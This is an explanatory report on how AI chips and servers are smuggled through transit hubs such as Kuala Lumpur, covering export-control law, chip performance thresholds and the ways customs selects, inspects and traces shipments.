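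CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports, citing court documents, that Hsu received the Chinese money through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. To a bank, the payments could look like sales to Southeast Asia, which fit the cover story better than a transfer from Shenzhen would have. Singapore's prosecutors also allege false end users, and prosecutors in a US case over Supermicro servers allege that dummy machines replaced the real ones during checks.

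After agents detained the New Jersey goods, Yuan and his colleagues allegedly tried to invent an end user after the fact. Fox quotes draft statements claiming that the baseboards were maintenance stock for use in the United States and that the servers were for renting out computing power. One of the group's documents lists the problems with this story: the Colorado company that had supposedly sold the goods was a shell that could not survive scrutiny, and there were no contracts, purchase orders or invoices between the supposed parties. Somebody would have to "fill in" these papers once the group had settled on a version. Yuan pointed out that the dates on the existing documents did not fit the new story and that investigators would surely have doubts.

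## Which laws let customs stop a server in transit

US export law applies to a Taiwanese-made AI server passing through Kuala Lumpur because the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology or software. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of this control for AI chips. But customs officers enforce only their own country's laws, so Malaysian officers cannot seize the server unless the shipment also breaks Malaysian law.

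The US government can still put pressure on the hubs. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its possible responses include import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and export bans on the foreign companies involved.

Malaysia has responded with its own rules. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that Deputy Trade Minister Sim Tze Tzin announced a review on 19 November. Local authorities would determine whether anyone had re-exported chips that came through Malaysia, and whether those shipments complied with Malaysian law. Data centre operators would also have to comply with the US rules.

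### Malaysia's directive on AI chips

Malaysia's export control law is the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Anyone exporting items on the government's strategic list, such as military equipment and nuclear materials, needs a permit. Section 12 of the Act is a catch-all control that covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited use. The government put AI chips under section 12.

The details are in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), which the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) issued on 14 July 2025. It sets out three steps:

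1. Anyone who intends to export AI chips, transship them or bring them in transit must notify the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days ahead, if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity".
2. The authorities decide whether the shipment may go ahead.
3. If it may, the shipper applies for a permit, attaching a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export control classification.

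A restricted activity is anything that supports the development, production, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, including missiles. It also includes taking part in transactions with people engaged in such work.

The third step makes the permit under Malaysian law depend on a US re-export licence. BIS presumes it will refuse to license re-exports of advanced AI chips to China, so a shipper with a Chinese buyer will almost never have one. Malaysia can refuse the permit because the licence is missing, without claiming to enforce US law.

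The directive covers chips above certain performance thresholds, as well as "computers", "electronic assemblies" and "components" that contain one. The shippers at Kuala Lumpur therefore gained no exemption by declaring their servers as components. The description could help them only by hiding from officers which chips were inside.

A crate in the airport's free zone counts as being in transit. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, the draft of the Act, defines bringing goods in transit as bringing them into the country in order to take them out again, on the same craft or another, whether or not they are unloaded. The definition excludes foreign craft passing through in accordance with international law, presumably including container ships sailing through the Strait of Malacca.

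The shipper must give notice 30 days before bringing the goods in, so if the June servers required notice, the shipper was already in breach when they landed. The papers reportedly listed Malaysia as a transit destination, which would make it hard for the shippers to argue that they meant the servers to stay there.

A shipper who claims that the servers are for a Malaysian data centre is in a better legal position. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. To act under the directive, customs officers would need evidence that the servers were going to leave Malaysia.

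### Whether the law requires a notice or a permit

News reports about the Kuala Lumpur seizures mention a missing permit, but the directive first requires a notice. MITI caused this confusion by describing the rule in three different ways.

| MITI document | Shipments covered | What the shipper must do |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement, July 2025 | All high-performance AI chips of US origin | Get a permit |
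| Directive 1/2025 | Chips above the thresholds, if the shipper knows or suspects a weapons link | Notify 30 days ahead, then apply for a permit if the authorities allow the shipment |
| Industry guideline | Chips above the thresholds, and chips that the shipper cannot classify | Send a form 30 days ahead, then get a permit if told to |

MITI's press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), is the simplest and broadest. The directive is narrower because of the weapons condition, but its text is not limited to American chips, so a Chinese-made chip above the thresholds would also count.

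MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* is the most practical of the three. The shipper fills in an "AI Chips Assessment" form with details including the chip model, end user, final destination and air waybill number. The secretariat then replies by email to say whether the shipment needs a permit. A forwarder who knows only the weight and number of the pallets cannot complete the form honestly without asking the customer what is in them.

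A shipper who follows the guideline will also satisfy the other two documents. The "missing permit" in the news reports therefore probably means that nobody began the process. According to The Star, customs said in June that it was investigating under section 12, and the airport's customs director reminded traders of the 30-day notice. The guideline describes the offence as a failure to comply with subsection 12(1), which contains the duty to notify. If prosecutors use this section in the case of the Kuala Lumpur servers, the charge will probably be failure to notify.

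MITI nevertheless treats the whole arrangement as a permit system. In July 2026 Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the measure as "non-automatic licensing", so the government can refuse permission (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

### Whether the rule applies without a link to weapons

Most buyers of smuggled AI chips probably want them for ordinary commercial AI. It is unclear whether Malaysian law requires anyone to notify MITI about shipments for that use.

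A month after the directive came out, the law firm Rahmat Lim wrote in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, a shipper who neither knows of nor has reason to suspect a weapons use does not have to give notice. The firm added that MITI might require notice in all cases anyway. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reads the directive the same way and questions how far it applies to chips that Chinese technology companies want for AI applications.

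The guideline requires the form for any chip above the thresholds, which shows that MITI wants notice in all cases. The directive also gives some support for this, because its paragraph on permits refers to "any person" who intends to ship such chips and does not repeat the weapons condition. But that paragraph describes what happens after the authorities have made a decision, and a decision normally follows a notice.

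The lawyers' reading seems legally stronger, because Parliament put the weapons condition into section 12 and a ministry cannot ordinarily widen a criminal offence by publishing a guideline. Malaysia's notification to the WTO also supports this reading, since it bases the measure partly on a 2004 UN Security Council resolution on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Prosecutors could still meet the condition without proving that the shipper knew of a weapons use, because reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough. The clause about transactions might also cover a sale of servers to a research institute that worked on missiles, even if the servers were for some other purpose. A consignment for an online retailer would be much harder to bring under the condition.

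The false papers suggest that the shippers knew the authorities might stop the servers, but they don't prove it, because someone worried only about US licensing would have had the same reason to lie.

MITI could argue that Directive 1/2025 itself put traders on notice, since it describes AI chips as goods that may have a restricted use. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), which covers other goods, is more explicit, because in it the Controller "informs" traders that the listed goods may be used in a restricted activity. But almost any powerful computer may be useful to a weapons designer, so even that notice would not meet the test in Directive 1/2025, under which the shipper must have grounds to suspect that these particular chips are "intended or likely" to be used in a restricted activity.

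Some AI servers may already be strategic items. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check the Strategic Items List as well, because goods on it need a permit whatever the shipper knows. One category in the directive covers computers that fall under an entry on that list and also exceed the AI chip thresholds. If the Kuala Lumpur servers were in that category, the weapons question would not matter. However, customs referred to unlisted items in June, so it does not seem to see the case this way.

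These doubts matter more in court than at the airport, because a conviction requires proof of every part of the offence. Officers generally need only reasonable suspicion of an offence to hold goods, and an undeclared AI server with an onward booking gives them fair grounds for suspicion.

### Penalties and possible changes to the Act

The guideline gives these maximum penalties for breaking subsection 12(1), where the goods are not arms:

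| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| With intent or knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | Fine of RM20 million |
| Without intent or knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | Fine of RM10 million |

The duty to notify arises only when the shipper knows or has grounds to suspect something, so the lower row probably covers people who should have been suspicious but were not, or who did not realise that they had to notify anyone. A careless forwarder could be one of them.

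A company can be fined up to RM20 million (about $4.9 million), which is 40% of the value that customs put on the October servers. Losing the servers permanently would cost their owner more than the fine. The fine is the greater risk for a forwarder that does not own them, and individuals at either company could go to prison.

A case may also end without a trial. MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022) explains that a 2017 amendment lets the government make offences under the Act compoundable, meaning the accused can settle by paying a sum of money. The government issued regulations for this in 2022. If they cover section 12 and the authorities settle the Kuala Lumpur cases, no judge will decide whether the directive requires a link to weapons.

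The government could remove the problem by adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List. In July 2025 MITI described the directive as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to do so. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*, MITI also planned a wider reform of the Act, with 33 amendments that it hoped to bring into force on 1 January 2026 if the legislation passed in time. Whether or not the wider reform took effect, AI chips had apparently not been added to the list by the summer of 2026. Customs was still using section 12 in June, and Malaysia still described the chips as unlisted in its July notification to the WTO.

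### Customs powers inside free zones

Malaysian criminal law also applies inside free zones. Under MITI's guideline, the directive covers exports, transit and transshipment through free industrial zones and free commercial zones. The guideline's warning signs include shipments to a free zone with an unclear onward destination, shell companies, and large deals with newly founded or unknown firms.

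Officers may also be able to rely on the false description. Malaysia's Customs Act 1967 makes false declarations an offence, and the directive warns that people who falsely declare AI chips may face action under other laws as well as the Strategic Trade Act. A false declaration charge would be much easier to prove, because the prosecutor would only have to show that the boxes contained complete servers and that the papers described something else. The prosecutor would not have to show how fast the chips were or what the buyer wanted them for.

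The charge depends on who told Malaysian officials what. For goods in transit, customs may have received only a manifest from the airline, which copied the description from a forwarder, who got it from a customer abroad. The person who made up the false description may never have made a declaration in Malaysia. Customs therefore has reason to question the local logistics company, which may have filed its own papers for the onward flight.

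### How the rules score a chip

Applying the directive requires knowing whether the chip exceeds the thresholds, which Malaysia took from the United States. Baker McKenzie notes that Malaysia's category for chips, 3U090, mirrors 3A090 in the American rules. Computers and other equipment containing the chips fall under 4U090 in Malaysia and 4A090 in the United States.

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

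TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula and manufacturers' datasheets both count this as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

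Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion, so the score is again about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from getting a lower score by quoting the speed for longer numbers. If the scores for different lengths differ, the highest one counts.

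Using the wrong speed from a datasheet can double a chip's calculated TPP. Nvidia's datasheets often give the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rules use the "dense" speed, which doesn't include this shortcut. Using the sparse 16-bit figure for the H100 would give a TPP of nearly 32,000. The H100 exceeds the threshold either way, but the same error could put a weaker chip over it.

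The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres, excluding silicon made with older, flat transistors. Without this measure, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could reconnect them.

A data centre chip is covered if it meets any of these conditions:

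- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

| Nvidia chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
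| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these conditions in October 2023. The chip's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density is just under 3.2. The earlier American rule included a test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS dropped that test because Nvidia had responded by slowing the connections on its models for China without reducing their computing speed.

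In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below the control thresholds. This did not change the thresholds that Malaysia copied three months later. A server with eight H20s is also below them, although the chips' scores add up to nearly 19,000, because the rule for computers applies to each chip's score separately.

If customs was right that the June servers in Kuala Lumpur needed a permit, they did not contain H20s, although H20s could explain why they were cheap for AI servers. They could have contained the older A100, which is just above the 4,800 threshold.

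Chips that are not meant for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it is covered.

The thresholds appear to be unchanged as of December 2026. The November rule still relies on categories 3A090 and 4A090, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes includes no new limit for individual chips. The rule now also applies TPP to whole data centres. Supplying Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of remote computing power now counts as "significant". That is the computing power of about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, slightly fewer than the 102 seized at Kuala Lumpur.

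The January 2026 rule on sales to China added a higher limit that determines how BIS reviews licence applications. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 qualifies easily, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell data centre chips do not qualify because their TPP is 36,000 or more. Chips with a TPP between 4,800 and 21,000 still need a licence.

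### Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong

The United States created the 4,800 threshold, which is not part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. Many governments take their control lists from the agreement, and its members, including Russia, change those lists by consensus. A hub that follows the international lists will therefore require a license for many sensitive electronics, but not necessarily for an H100.

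Singapore licenses strategic goods and has a catch-all control related to weapons of mass destruction, but it does not commit to enforcing US rules. A minister told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025). The minister added that the government expected companies to consider such rules where they applied. Singapore Customs repeated the message in a circular that April.

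Prosecutors in Singapore have used fraud law instead. They have charged three men and allege that two of them conspired to deceive the server makers Dell and Supermicro about who would get the machines. The alleged victims are the sellers, so that part of the case does not depend on whether Singapore controls the chips. It also need not depend on where the servers ended up, if prosecutors can show that the men's assurances to the sellers were false when they gave them. Fraud by false representation can carry up to 20 years in prison in Singapore, twice the Malaysian maximum for failing to notify.

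An investigation under the Malaysian rule can start with the goods, but fraud law is much less useful to an officer looking at a crate. The evidence is in emails and contracts between the buyer and the manufacturer, which customs will not normally have seen. If a server is only changing aircraft in Singapore, the buyer may also have lied in another country. Fraud charges are better suited to an investigation that starts with a company.

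Diverted servers usually start in Taiwan, because much of the world's AI hardware comes from there. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires permits for "strategic high-tech commodities", but it has traditionally reserved criminal penalties for a short list of restricted destinations and punished many other unlicensed exports with fines. Forgery law covers some of these other cases, because a false entry in a business document is itself a crime. Prosecutors who find an invented end user or destination in the papers can therefore bring a case without relying on the trade law's penalties.

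Hong Kong licenses goods on its own strategic commodities list and has long refused to enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions. Its customs officers can also act against misdescribed cargo, because importing or exporting goods not recorded in the manifest is an offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison and a fine of HK$2 million. An officer who finds AI chips in a box that should contain something else can use this power without checking whether the chips' performance puts them on the list. If the manifest describes the chips correctly, this offence does not apply, even if the shipment breaks US law.

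## How customs picks a shipment and identifies what is in it

Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport can open crates in the free zone, but they cannot open all of them, so someone has to choose which to open and then identify what is inside. Malaysian customs has not published how it chose the shipments of AI servers it seized in 2026 or how it identified their contents. The reports mention an inspection, and The Next Web adds that in June officers opened a consignment logged for the free zone.

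Customs services rarely disclose more than this. In the *Handbook of best practices for strategic trade control enforcement at ports* (King's College London), Osborne (2023) advises them to keep their screening methods secret, even from partner countries, so that criminals cannot learn to evade them. The World Customs Organization (WCO) has a compendium on risk management but restricts the volume on profiling and targeting to its members.

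Osborne's guidance is general, covering seaports and weapons-related goods of every kind. The US government has published warning signs specific to AI chips, but it wrote them for sellers. An officer at an airport hub would have to adapt both, and nobody outside Malaysian customs knows how far its officers do so.

### Cargo data and risk profiles

The hypothetical crate from Taiwan is waiting in Kuala Lumpur for a flight to Hong Kong, described as "computer parts". Customs first sees it as a line in the airline's manifest.

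Osborne divides the screening of cargo papers into three steps. First, officers get as exact a description of the goods as they can from the wording, the tariff code or the manufacturer's name. Second, they check whether such goods are controlled. Third, if the goods are controlled, they check whether the shipper has the right licence. A crate declared as "computer parts" passes at the second step because that description doesn't match anything on a control list.

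Customs can also catch a misdeclared shipment by using a risk profile, a set of features that helps it choose which shipments to inspect. According to Osborne, most of the features concern the goods and the end user, but a profile also includes the exporter's record and the risk of diversion. Building a profile is impractical for a single port, so the licensing authority or a central customs office does it, since either can collect information from across the government.

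Several of Osborne's warning signs could apply to the crate:

- The importer or exporter has never traded before.
- The recipient is a trading company, which will probably pass the goods on.
- The purchase is out of proportion to the buyer, such as a $15 million order from a company with a budget of $100,000.
- An agent is pressing customs to release the goods quickly.
- The route is slow or expensive for no commercial reason.

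The crate takes a suspiciously long route from Taipei to Hong Kong. The cities are about 800 kilometres apart, and the detour through Kuala Lumpur is about seven times as long. An officer will notice this only by connecting the two flights, and the second one has a new waybill with a Malaysian sender. Legitimate cargo also takes unusual routes, because airlines and forwarders combine loads at hubs.

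Customs can build a profile only from the data it receives, and free zones often leave gaps in that data. The WCO's draft *Practical Guidance on Free Zones* (2020) recommends a declaration when goods enter a zone and another when they leave, with an opportunity to scan or open them both times. Some countries require no declaration on entry because they do not count the goods as imported. In others, the papers go to the zone's authority or operator, and customs has limited access to them. Some zones still use paper records, which a computer cannot score for risk.

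*Where there's a will, there's a way*, an article about the WCO's training programme, notes that transit countries often get very little shipping information or get it at very short notice. An officer may have only the hours between two flights to ask for an invoice.

Singapore and Georgia have better arrangements. According to the WCO, Singapore Customs can view free zone operators' cargo systems directly, and Georgia has programmed warning signs specific to its free zones into its customs software.

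Officers also need permission to enter a free zone. CITES (2025), the body that oversees the wildlife trade convention, points out that an international standard lets customs inspect goods there at any time. But the WCO found that some customs services may enter only when they have concrete evidence of an offence, which they may never get if the zone operator holds all the data. Malaysian officers do not seem to have this problem at Kuala Lumpur's airport, where they found both the contraband cigarettes of August 2025 and the servers of October 2026 by inspecting free zone warehouses.

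Malaysia has data that most hubs lack. Its 30-day notice for AI chips includes the air waybill number, so customs could match the notices against the manifest and set aside the matching shipments. A smuggler will not send a notice, but customs would have fewer heavy boxes of computer equipment left to check. Customs has not said whether it does this.

Many countries also run a trusted trader scheme, which the WCO recommends. Companies with a good record file fewer documents or skip some checks, so officers can spend their time on other companies. A smuggler can exploit this by hiring a trusted forwarder that does not know the boxes contain AI servers.

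### The American warning signs for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs of diversion. The guidance is for sellers, who know that the goods are AI chips. A customs officer looking at a shipment declared as "computer parts" does not know this and can see only some of the signs.

| Warning sign | What an officer at a hub could check |
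|---|---|
| The final recipient is a freight forwarder, mail centre or other firm with no use for many AI chips | The name on the waybill, although honest shipments also name forwarders |
| The address is a home, a virtual office or a law firm | A map or company register |
| The company has little or no presence online | A web search |
| The address matches or resembles that of a company on a US restricted list | The published lists |
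| The customer bought no AI chips before October 2022, or far more afterwards | Little, without the sellers' records |
| The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Little, without contacting the data centre |
| The buyer will not disclose where its parent company is based | Little, because the buyer answers to the seller |

A first purchase of AI chips after October 2022 is a weak sign of diversion. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first US chip controls took effect that month, so many honest companies also bought their first AI chips after that date. This criterion would flag much of Malaysia's data centre industry.

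The recipient is more useful. In Operation Gatekeeper, the export declarations for the "adapters" listed a freight facility in Toronto as the ultimate destination, which is almost exactly what BIS describes. But the officer would also have needed a reason to think the adapters were AI chips, because sending ordinary adapters to a freight facility is not very suspicious.

An adequate power supply is the hardest thing for a front company to fake, if anyone asks about it. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 72 of them would need more than 700 kilowatts before cooling, which a company renting two rooms above a shop cannot supply. BIS recommends additional scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 1,000 such servers before cooling. A buyer who orders 30 or 72 at a time can stay far below that threshold.

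### Tip-offs and foreign intelligence

An informant, an investigation or a foreign government can point customs to a shipment whose papers look ordinary. Osborne treats such information as a separate reason to inspect, alongside the documents and physical signs such as a broken seal.

A Hong Kong case shows how the methods combine. Hong Kong Customs (2025) announced that "intelligence analysis and risk assessment" had led officers to a container due to leave for Malaysia by sea. The papers listed metals, server boards, printed circuit boards, hard drives and wires. On 23 December officers opened the container and found suspected smuggled goods worth about HK$7 million (roughly $900,000), including integrated circuits, resistors and heat sinks.

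The announcement does not mention AI chips, and the container was heading away from China, so this was probably a different trade from the one at Kuala Lumpur. The case is still a useful comparison because the false papers described one kind of electronics as another. Officers already suspected the shipment, so they did not have to find the contradiction in the manifest.

Customs services can pass such leads to one another, but they rarely did so in one large operation. *Where There's a Way, There's a Will* (McColm, Ali and colleagues) describes Operation Cosmo 2, a search for weapons-related goods that the WCO organised in 2018 with 114 participating countries and international organisations. Participants reported more than 30,000 risk assessments but sent only 33 messages about suspicious shipments through the WCO's secure system. They may also have shared leads in other ways, such as by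 telephone.

### The arithmetic of choosing what to open

Even a good risk profile mostly picks out innocent shipments, because almost all shipments are innocent. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 10,000 shipments pass through a hub and 10 are illicit. A profile that flags 60% of illicit shipments and 2% of legitimate ones would select 6 of the 10 and about 200 of the other 9,990. If officers open every flagged shipment, about 3% of their inspections find an illicit one, and the remaining 4 illicit shipments leave the hub uninspected.

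If the officers had picked 206 boxes at random, they would have expected to find an average of 0.2 illicit shipments, a hit rate of 0.1%. A box chosen using the profile is about 29 times as likely to be illicit.

The general formula is:

hit rate = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of shipments that are illicit, s is the share of illicit shipments that the profile flags, and f is the share of honest shipments that it flags. When illicit shipments are rare, the hit rate is close to p × s / f. In the example, that is 0.1% × 60% / 2%, or 3%.

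If descriptions are vague and the waybills name only forwarders, the profile will miss more smugglers and flag more honest traders. Suppose it now flags 30% of illicit shipments and 5% of the rest. Officers would have to open about 500 boxes to find 3 illicit ones.

| Invented case | Illicit shipments in 10,000 | Flagged: illicit / honest | Boxes opened | Illicit found, on average | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
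| Random choice | 10 | no profile | 206 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| Good profile | 10 | 60% / 2% | 206 | 6 | 2.9% |
| Poor data | 10 | 30% / 5% | 503 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Rarer offence | 1 | 60% / 2% | 201 | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Poor data and rarer offence | 1 | 30% / 5% | 500 | 0.3 | 0.06% |

Diverted AI servers are among the rarer offences, and a hub may see only a few such consignments in a year among all its other cargo. If one shipment in 10,000 is illicit, officers using the same good profile will open about 330 shipments for each illicit one they find. A manager seeing those results may reasonably move the officers to drugs or cigarettes, where they will find more.

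Customs can improve the odds of finding an illicit shipment in each inspection by checking documents before opening boxes. Suppose officers ask for the invoice and packing list for all 206 flagged shipments in the good-profile case. If the papers look wrong for 5 of the 6 illicit shipments and 20 of the 200 honest ones, officers need to open only 25 shipments, and one in five will be illicit. However, they will release one more illicit shipment because its papers agreed with each other.

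Officers may also open a box and not recognise what is in it. If officers recognised only half of the AI servers they saw, the good profile would yield 3 finds instead of 6. The other 3 shipments would leave with a clean inspection on their record, which might lower the shipper's risk score next time.

Real figures for weapons-related goods are lower than the 3% in the example. McColm and colleagues report that Cosmo 2 participants made over 8,000 physical inspections and 18 seizures during three intensive weeks, or about one seizure per 440 inspections (0.2%). The search covered many kinds of goods and many countries with little experience of the work, so the rate for AI servers at one well-run airport could be quite different. Some boxes that officers opened but did not seize may also have held controlled goods with a valid licence.

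Nobody knows the real value of p for AI servers, and general statistics for free zones don't help. Kagawa and Omi (2020) explain in *WCO's development of draft "Practical Guidance on Free Zones"* that the seizures reported to the WCO do not support any statistics on illicit trade there. This makes it hard to judge whether Malaysian officers could have found both server shipments by luck. If one shipment in 1,000 were illicit, officers would need to open about 2,000 at random to find two, which a busy cargo airport could manage. If diverted AI servers are much rarer than that, a tip or a very good profile is the better explanation.

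### What weight can reveal

Osborne lists a weight that does not fit the description as one reason to inspect a shipment. Nvidia's DGX H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms in its packaging. If a manifest shows 30 pieces with a total weight of 5,100 kilograms, they average 170 kilograms each, and very few computer components are that heavy.

The check depends on how the shipper counts pieces. A pallet of memory modules or hard drives can weigh as much as a server, so if the shipper counts pallets instead of boxes, the weight per piece looks normal.

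Value per kilogram helps only when the shipper declares an honest price, and even then it can show that a box is unusually valuable but not what it contains. The Kuala Lumpur servers were worth roughly $1,100 to $2,400 a kilogram including packaging, if they weighed about as much as a DGX H100. A $600 smartphone in a 400-gram box falls within that range, at $1,500 a kilogram.

### What an X-ray can and cannot show

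An X-ray lets officers look inside a crate without breaking the seal. *The challenges of X-ray image analysis and the value of training* (Bracceschi, 2021) explains that dense and thick objects absorb more of the rays and so look darker. Machines that use two X-ray energies can also estimate the type of material, and usually show organic matter in orange, metals in blue, and mixtures in green. If the rays cannot get through an area, it appears dark blue or black, and officers should scan again from another angle or open the box.

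Scanning works well when the declared and actual goods are made of different materials or have very different shapes. In April 2025, officers at Kuala Lumpur airport's mail centre scanned a package declared as books, clothes and toys, according to Bernama's *KL Customs Thwarts Smuggling Of Agri-Drones, Liquor, Cannabis Buds*. The scan revealed about 10 kilograms of cannabis flowers. Paper and cloth are organic, like cannabis, so the officers presumably noticed the shape or texture.

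An AI server declared as computer components produces no such contrast, because the image should show metal, circuit boards, fans and power supplies, which are computer components. A trained officer might still recognise the server from the regular pattern of eight large, identical heat sinks over its eight chips. If the papers listed small adapters, that pattern would seriously contradict them.

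Bracceschi notes that people have trouble recognising shapes they have not already learned, and that a screener may have only a few minutes to examine a complicated image of a vehicle. In a 2020 international study of cargo screening in general, about 11 hours of computer-based training increased screeners' correct identifications by 8% on average and reduced false alarms by 6%. A customs service could add pictures of AI servers to such training at little cost, but it is not publicly known whether Malaysia has done so.

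Even a perfect X-ray image of a server would not reliably identify its chips. Their model numbers are printed or etched on surfaces, and ink absorbs almost no X-rays. Heat sinks cover the chips, and several servers on one pallet overlap in the image. *US Seaports*, an undated trade article, puts the finest detail a cargo X-ray can resolve at around 2 millimetres. Smaller scanners for single boxes can resolve finer detail, but the circuits on a chip are still tens of thousands of times too small.

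The H20, which is below Malaysia's thresholds, makes the problem worse. Nvidia made it by disabling part of the H100's silicon design, and it sells both chips on the same type of eight-chip baseboard. On an X-ray, a server with eight H20s and one with eight H100s would look practically the same.

Osborne similarly calls X-ray scanning "relatively ineffective" for identifying export-controlled goods in general. The handbook's example is a pump, because an X-ray image cannot distinguish a controlled pump from an uncontrolled one.

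Software does not remove this limit. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) reviews programs that compare an image with the tariff code on the manifest, but those codes stand for categories as broad as live animals or vegetable products. *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a program that sorts cargo images into 22 categories. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but a program that correctly identified a shipment as "computer equipment" would only confirm the smuggler's description, because the image does not show what the smuggler lied about.

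### Labels and part numbers

The remaining option is to open the box. Osborne notes that model numbers and manufacturers' names can identify goods, and they are usually the quickest way to identify an AI server. An officer who reads "H100" on a label can look up the chip's performance in a minute.

The label on the outside of a server may not be enough to identify the chips inside, because manufacturers offer the same chassis with different chips. Dell, for example, has sold its XE9680 with A100s, H100s and H200s. The model number shows that it is an AI server, but the officer may need the full order code, or the label on the baseboard or the chips, to find out which chips it contains.

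To reach those labels, an inspector may have to pull out a heavy tray and remove heat sinks from a machine worth several hundred thousand dollars. Osborne recommends that the law protect inspectors from liability for damage and delay. Without that protection, an inspector who is only mildly suspicious has a good reason not to check the labels.

Labels can also be false. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents could not identify 23 baseboards because of their "SANDKYAN" stickers. But covering the original label can make a shipment more suspicious, since a reseller may have innocent reasons to add a sticker but few to hide the manufacturer's part number.

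Nvidia's software can read the model, part number and serial number stored in a working chip's memory. These are much more reliable than a label, because changing the stored data is far harder than printing a sticker.

In practice, the machine is difficult to switch on. An eight-chip server needs a suitable high-voltage power supply, somebody who knows how to start it, and often an operating system that the seller has not installed. A loose baseboard cannot start without a matching chassis, which may be one reason the agents in New Jersey got no further with the 23 baseboards.

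### Serial numbers and the maker's records

Officers can use the part number, which identifies the product, to decide whether the goods are controlled. They need the serial number, which identifies the individual unit, to find out where the goods came from.

An AI server has separate serial numbers for its chassis, its baseboard and each chip. The manufacturer normally records which parts went into each server and who bought it, so customs can compare the serial numbers in the crate with the manufacturer's records. If a chip's number belongs to a different server, somebody has rebuilt the server or swapped its labels.

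Tracing the invented crate would take several requests. Nvidia has a record of selling the chips to a manufacturer in Taiwan, and the manufacturer has a record of selling the finished server to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor's invoice names the Malaysian company that claimed to be building a data centre. The trail probably ends with that company, because it has no reason to keep honest records of what it did next.

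Investigators can therefore use serial numbers to trace a server to its last documented sale, and the person who diverted it is often the buyer in that sale or somebody close to them. The serial number doesn't prove this, because the Malaysian company might have resold the server in good faith, or a thief might have taken it. Second-hand machines are even harder to trace, because they may have changed owners several times without anybody telling the manufacturer. A later warranty claim or technical support request can fill in some of the missing history.

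Tracing serial numbers would be especially useful for the two Kuala Lumpur consignments. If the June and October numbers led to the same distributor or the same order, that would support customs' suspicion of a single network. If the numbers within one consignment came from many orders, the shipper probably collected the servers from resellers. Customs has not said whether it traced the numbers.

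Malaysian officers cannot force a company in Taiwan or California to share its records. They would have to ask the company to cooperate or go through the authorities there, and either can take longer than a crate normally stays in a warehouse. So tracing is mostly useful for investigating goods that customs has already detained.

Inspectors who rely on serial number labels can also miss a substituted machine. Prosecutors in the US case over Supermicro servers allege that dummy machines stood in for real ones during checks. A dummy could pass a check of labels against a list if someone had moved the right labels onto it. Reading the serial numbers from the chips themselves would expose the substitution, because an empty dummy has no chips.

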